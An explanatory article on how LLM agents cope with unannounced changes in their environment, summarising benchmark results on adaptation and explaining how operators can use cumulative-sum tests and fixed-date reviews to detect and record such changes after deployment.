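Training can improve adaptation, especially when it includes changed environments. Ordinary training on terminal tasks raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. Training only in normal conditions may therefore widen the gap between the two. When half of the training tasks had a changed environment, the model reached 27.6% on new changed tasks and still solved 56.2% of the original ones.

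### Changing a hidden rule halfway through

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the change during the run. The benchmark has 256 episodes, and in each one an agent handles 96 cases in 12 batches. In one episode, a production supervisor chooses among four interventions, from leaving a work order alone to moving it to another production line. Each case comes with eight numbers, only three of which matter, and the agent can submit test cases of its own to work out which. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, another number replaces one of the three and the effect of a second one reverses, without the agent being told.

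The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for the best possible ones. Of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 67, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 62. Six models scored well enough before the change for a drop to show, and they fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The episodes ended before any model had fully recovered, so the test gives only a lower limit on recovery time.

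The researchers also asked each model which numbers mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. In 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes with both answers, the two answers were identical:

| Model | Same answer before and after | Identified the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 29.4% | 14.5% |
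| **Qwen3.5 9B** | 29.6% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 33.3% | 0% |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 44.3% | 0% |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 54.2% | 2.4% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 65.6% | 0% |

Changing an answer doesn't necessarily improve it. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in two thirds of episodes but never got the whole change right, so it may have been guessing both times. The 36.3% figure therefore understates how often the models misunderstood the change.

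The models found reversed effects less often than replaced numbers, identifying 10.8% of the reversals and 33.5% of the removals and additions. After the change in the production example, GPT-6 Sol submitted two test cases that differed only in the trend of the line's output, the number whose effect had reversed. It still reported the effect's old direction at the end.

An average over the whole episode can hide a sharp drop at the switch. GPT-6 Sol's score fell sharply there, but removing the change, as the unchanged control does, raised its whole-episode score by only 0.6 points, compared with an average of 5.3 points across the seven models with this control. GPT-6 Sol submitted 99 different test cases per episode with the change and 57 without it, so extra exploration may have made up for part of the loss.

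### Agents that drop their own rules

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that writes down rules about its environment, checks them by experiment, and drops any that the results contradict. In one set of tests, the agent had to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room, over 40 consecutive episodes of at most 24 steps each. Only the blue key opened the door in the first 20 episodes, and only the green key in the last 20. A red key matched the door but never opened it. Two harder versions added hidden rules, such as the box being liftable only after the agent had shut the door and put down the key.

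The researchers compared EvoBelief with the same kind of agent acting without any learned rules, and with WorldEvolver, an earlier system that updates its picture of the environment from its prediction errors. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Success rates before and after the switch, over 60 episodes each, were:

| Version | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key only** | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |
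| **Key and a rule about the box** | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| **Key and a rule about the door** | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |

EvoBelief's rise from 62% to 95% doesn't mean that the switch helped, because the agent started with no rules and its first-half score includes the episodes it spent learning them. The agent without learned rules never relied on the blue key, so it had little to lose when the key changed. These results are good evidence that testing and updating rules helps in a changing environment, but they don't separate the value of dropping an old rule from the value of learning rules in the first place. A more direct comparison would use an agent that had learned the blue-key rule and couldn't drop it.

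The record of a single run is more informative about the switch. The blue-key rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. EvoBelief stopped relying on it after the second failure, succeeded again in episode 24, and confirmed the green-key rule in episode 26. Actions in this world never fail at random, so one failure would have been enough to reject the rule, and waiting for a second delayed the agent. But real tools sometimes fail temporarily, so an agent that abandoned a rule after every failure would often be wrong.

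### How far such small worlds carry over

The changes in these tests are sudden, complete and lasting, and the agent usually sees the result of an action at once. A real outage may affect only some customers, grow over several hours, and end before the agent has adapted. A refund agent may not find out for days that a payment never arrived. But real suppliers post notices and staff can warn an agent, and AGNI's results with disclosed changes suggest that a warning helps a great deal.

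A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang and colleagues argue that agents already struggle in their simplified setting, so it is fair to doubt that the same agents would notice a subtler change without help. A good result is weaker evidence, partly because a benchmark that changes something in every run rewards agents for suspecting a change. An agent that rechecked all its assumptions after each failure could score well but waste a lot of time in a deployment where regimes change twice a year.

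AGNI is the closest of the three to ordinary work, since folders on real computers become read-only too. But Singh and colleagues say their tests don't establish that agents adapt reliably to multiple changes, in very long tasks, or in open-ended use.

An operator can't get a detection delay for its own agent from any of these studies, but it can reuse their design. In a copy of the live system, the refund agent could process 200 ordinary requests before the main tool starts returning success messages without paying anyone. The number of requests the agent then handles before checking whether a payment arrived would be a useful estimate of its detection delay in that system.

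### The cumulative-sum test

After release, the operator has to notice changes too. A standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. It adds up evidence of a change from one task to the next and raises an alarm when there is enough. Suppose an agent normally fails 5% of tasks and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 20%:

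1. Give each failure ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 points, and each success ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17 points. Dividing both by 0.17 gives the more convenient scores of about +8 and −1.
2. Add each task's points to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 37.

A failure counts for eight times as much as a success because it is four times as likely in the bad regime, whereas a success is only slightly less likely. Here is a bad run of nine tasks:

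| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | success | failure | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | failure |
| **Total** | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 29 | 37 |

A running total can track failures after release by adding 8 points for each failed task and subtracting 1 for each success, without going below zero. In normal conditions, about one task in 20 fails, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At a failure rate of 20%, it rises by 0.8 points per task on average (0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1).

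The reset to zero keeps a good record from hiding a new problem. If an agent has completed 10,000 tasks with 5% failures and then fails 20% of the next 100, its failure rate since release rises only from 5% to 5.15%. Counters that let successes build up without limit have the same fault. Zhou and colleagues found that two such counters, modelled on existing agent-memory systems, left about half of 156 outdated memories in use at the end of a test, compared with 2% for a rule that weighted failures properly.

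### How long the alarm takes

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but detects real changes later. If the operator accepts one false alarm per A tasks on average, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

**delay ≈ ln(A) / [q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))],**

where q₀ is the old failure rate and q₁ the new one. The bottom line is the average evidence per task after the change. With rates of 5% and 20%, it is 0.14, so one false alarm per 10,000 tasks gives a delay of 9.21/0.14, or about 66 tasks.

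This approximation is most accurate when false alarms are extremely rare, and it is too pessimistic here. With scores of +8 and −1 and a threshold of 37, an exact calculation gives one false alarm per 10,800 tasks and an average delay of about 43 tasks.

Even a 43-task delay is too long for a short regime. If a visit lasts 50 tasks, it ends before the alarm about 30% of the time. Averaged over all visits, only about 15 of the 50 tasks come after the alarm, so calling in staff at that point would leave more than two thirds of the tasks unprotected. If a visit lasts 500 tasks, the same delay hardly matters.

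Giving failures and successes equal weight delays detection. A counter that adds 1 for a failure, subtracts 1 for a success and raises an alarm at 3 has one false alarm per 8,040 tasks, but takes 135 tasks on average to detect a rise in the failure rate to 20%. Even at that rate the total tends to fall, so the counter reaches 3 only after an unlucky streak of failures. Zhou and colleagues prove that the same problem occurs with any change that leaves the failure rate below half. For a rise from 5% to 25% and about one false alarm per 160,000 uses, their weighted rule detected the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as equal weights.

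### What makes an alarm faster or slower

Signals from the environment can shorten the delay. If 1% of tool calls time out in normal service and 30% do in an outage, the formula above gives 12 calls instead of 66 tasks, and the agent may make several calls per task. The operator also doesn't have to wait for the tasks to finish. However, a rise in timeouts shows only that the tool has changed, and the agent may not be failing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) makes a similar point about changes in a model's outputs, which can be seen without knowing the right answers but don't by themselves establish worse performance.

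Pooling results across copies of an agent helps when they all face the same regime. Twenty copies produce 43 results after about two tasks each. But if only one of the 20 is affected and its failure rate rises from 5% to 20%, the overall rate rises to just 5.75%, which the pooled test would be very slow to detect. The operator can also run separate tests for each district or tool, but this produces more false alarms.

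Late outcomes can cancel all of these gains. If the agent handles 500 tasks a day and the operator needs two days to learn whether a refund arrived, about 1,000 tasks pass before the first outcome from the new regime is known. Small changes are also slow to detect. A test tuned to detect a rise to 20% would take roughly 300 tasks to detect a rise to 10%, because the total would fall slightly on average. If the operator knows only a range for the new failure rate, Zhou and colleagues recommend tuning the test to the lower end.

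Gradual change is difficult for any test that compares current behavior with a recent baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found in simulations that a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as agents learned and drifted, while a moving baseline avoided them but could miss a slow decline by shifting along with it. An operator can use both and investigate when they disagree.

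### Monitoring agents in use

Several research teams are adapting these methods to language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to how surprising an agent's behaviour is on several channels. The monitors learn what is normal from healthy runs alone, which is attractive for regimes that have never occurred, since nobody has examples of failure in them. They can also raise an alarm before the task's outcome is known. But the study tested them on only four kinds of deliberately injected failure, which it describes as a narrow part of the range of real failures.

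*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies a change on a much smaller scale, the point in a single answer where a model starts to make things up. A learned version of CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens (pieces of words) to detect this change, compared with 31 for a simpler method with the same false-alarm rate. These delays exclude the cases the detector missed, so they underestimate the delay across all cases.

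Methods for acting on such alarms are less developed. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, found that researchers commonly monitor three things: the agent's memory and retrieved documents, changes to its tools, and shifts in its environment or workload. It describes turning these signals into rules for retesting or restricting the agent as an unsolved problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reached a similar view after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes validated methods as still at an early stage. It lists detecting drift among the challenges and how often to monitor among the open questions.

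### When to stop relying on the old estimate

An alarm can show that results have changed without identifying the cause. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests that an alarm could trigger recalibration, human review, a fallback system or the suspension of a feature. Xie adds that after a change of regime, operators may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions.

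Suspending everything at each alarm would be excessive, because most alarms may be false. In the hourly model of power cuts at the start, an outage began about every 209 days. At 500 tasks a day, the test above raises a false alarm about every 22 days, or nearly ten for each real outage. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about 16 tasks to the delay, which is worthwhile if outages last for hundreds of tasks. If outages are shorter, the operator can keep the sensitive alarm and have someone check the tools and the incoming requests before suspending anything.

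What the operator finds should decide which figures to keep using:

| Finding | What to do with the estimates |
|---|---|
| **Nothing unusual, and results return to normal** | Keep them, and record a false alarm |
| **A known regime, with results like those of earlier visits** | Keep the long-run average, but use that regime's score until the visit ends |
| **A known regime, with much worse results than before** | Suspend that regime's score and any average that depends on it |
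| **A regime nobody has scored** | Treat the agent's success rate as unknown while it lasts |
| **A changed model, prompt or tool** | Suspend all scores that the change could affect, and retest |

In the second case, the long-run average already accounts for bad spells, so the average still holds when a new one begins, but it is the wrong figure to use for the next few hours. In the fourth case, the operator should limit the agent to actions that staff can reverse, or give staff the tasks where a failure would be serious.

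The operator then needs enough new results to trust the agent again. Zhou and colleagues start collecting evidence for a stored memory from zero whenever the facts behind it change. In one of their examples, a memory was trusted after 33 checked answers. A change then cut its accuracy from 100% to 37%, and the detector dropped it on the fourth answer. They also prove that when facts change too quickly compared with the rate of checking, no safe method can rely on memories for rarely asked questions, because the facts change again before enough evidence is collected. Likewise, if an operator's outages last 50 tasks, one outage is too short to establish a new score, so the evidence has to build up over several outages.

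### Adding new visits without picking the dramatic ones

People remember the worst crises, and an alarm based on failures detects the worst ones most reliably. Suppose an agent scores 90% in each of six mild tool outages and 60% in each of four severe ones. If the alarm goes off only in the severe outages and the operator records only those, the agent's outage score will be 60% instead of its 78% average across all ten, and outages will seem rarer than they are.

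The operator can avoid this by writing down in advance what counts as a visit, based on signals from the environment such as the tool's error rate, and then recording every visit, including those that caused no trouble. Reviewing the logs on fixed dates, such as once a quarter, will catch visits that no alarm detected. Fixed dates also matter because a record updated only after a crisis always ends with a crisis, which biases the regime shares.

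Each visit should start at the change rather than the alarm, because counting only the tasks after the alarm would leave out the switch itself, when the agent may have done worst. The last time the CUSUM total was zero gives a rough starting date, but the tool's own logs will often give a better one.

With few visits, one new result can move a regime's score a long way. If v earlier visits have an average score of m and the new visit scores x, the new average with equal weights is

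m + (x − m) / (v + 1).

The agent in the earlier sample report scored 84% and 70% in its two crises, an average of 77%. A third crisis at 50% would lower the average to 68%, and one at 90% would raise it to 81%. Shifts this large are not a reason to exclude the third crisis.

Operators usually repair an agent after a crisis goes badly, which makes the next score hard to interpret. The crisis after an unusually bad one will probably be milder, so the agent is likely to do better even if the repair did nothing. To check whether the repair helped, operators can run the old and new versions on a replay of the same crisis. They should record each score under the version that produced it, and still include crises that the old version handled badly when counting how often crises happen.
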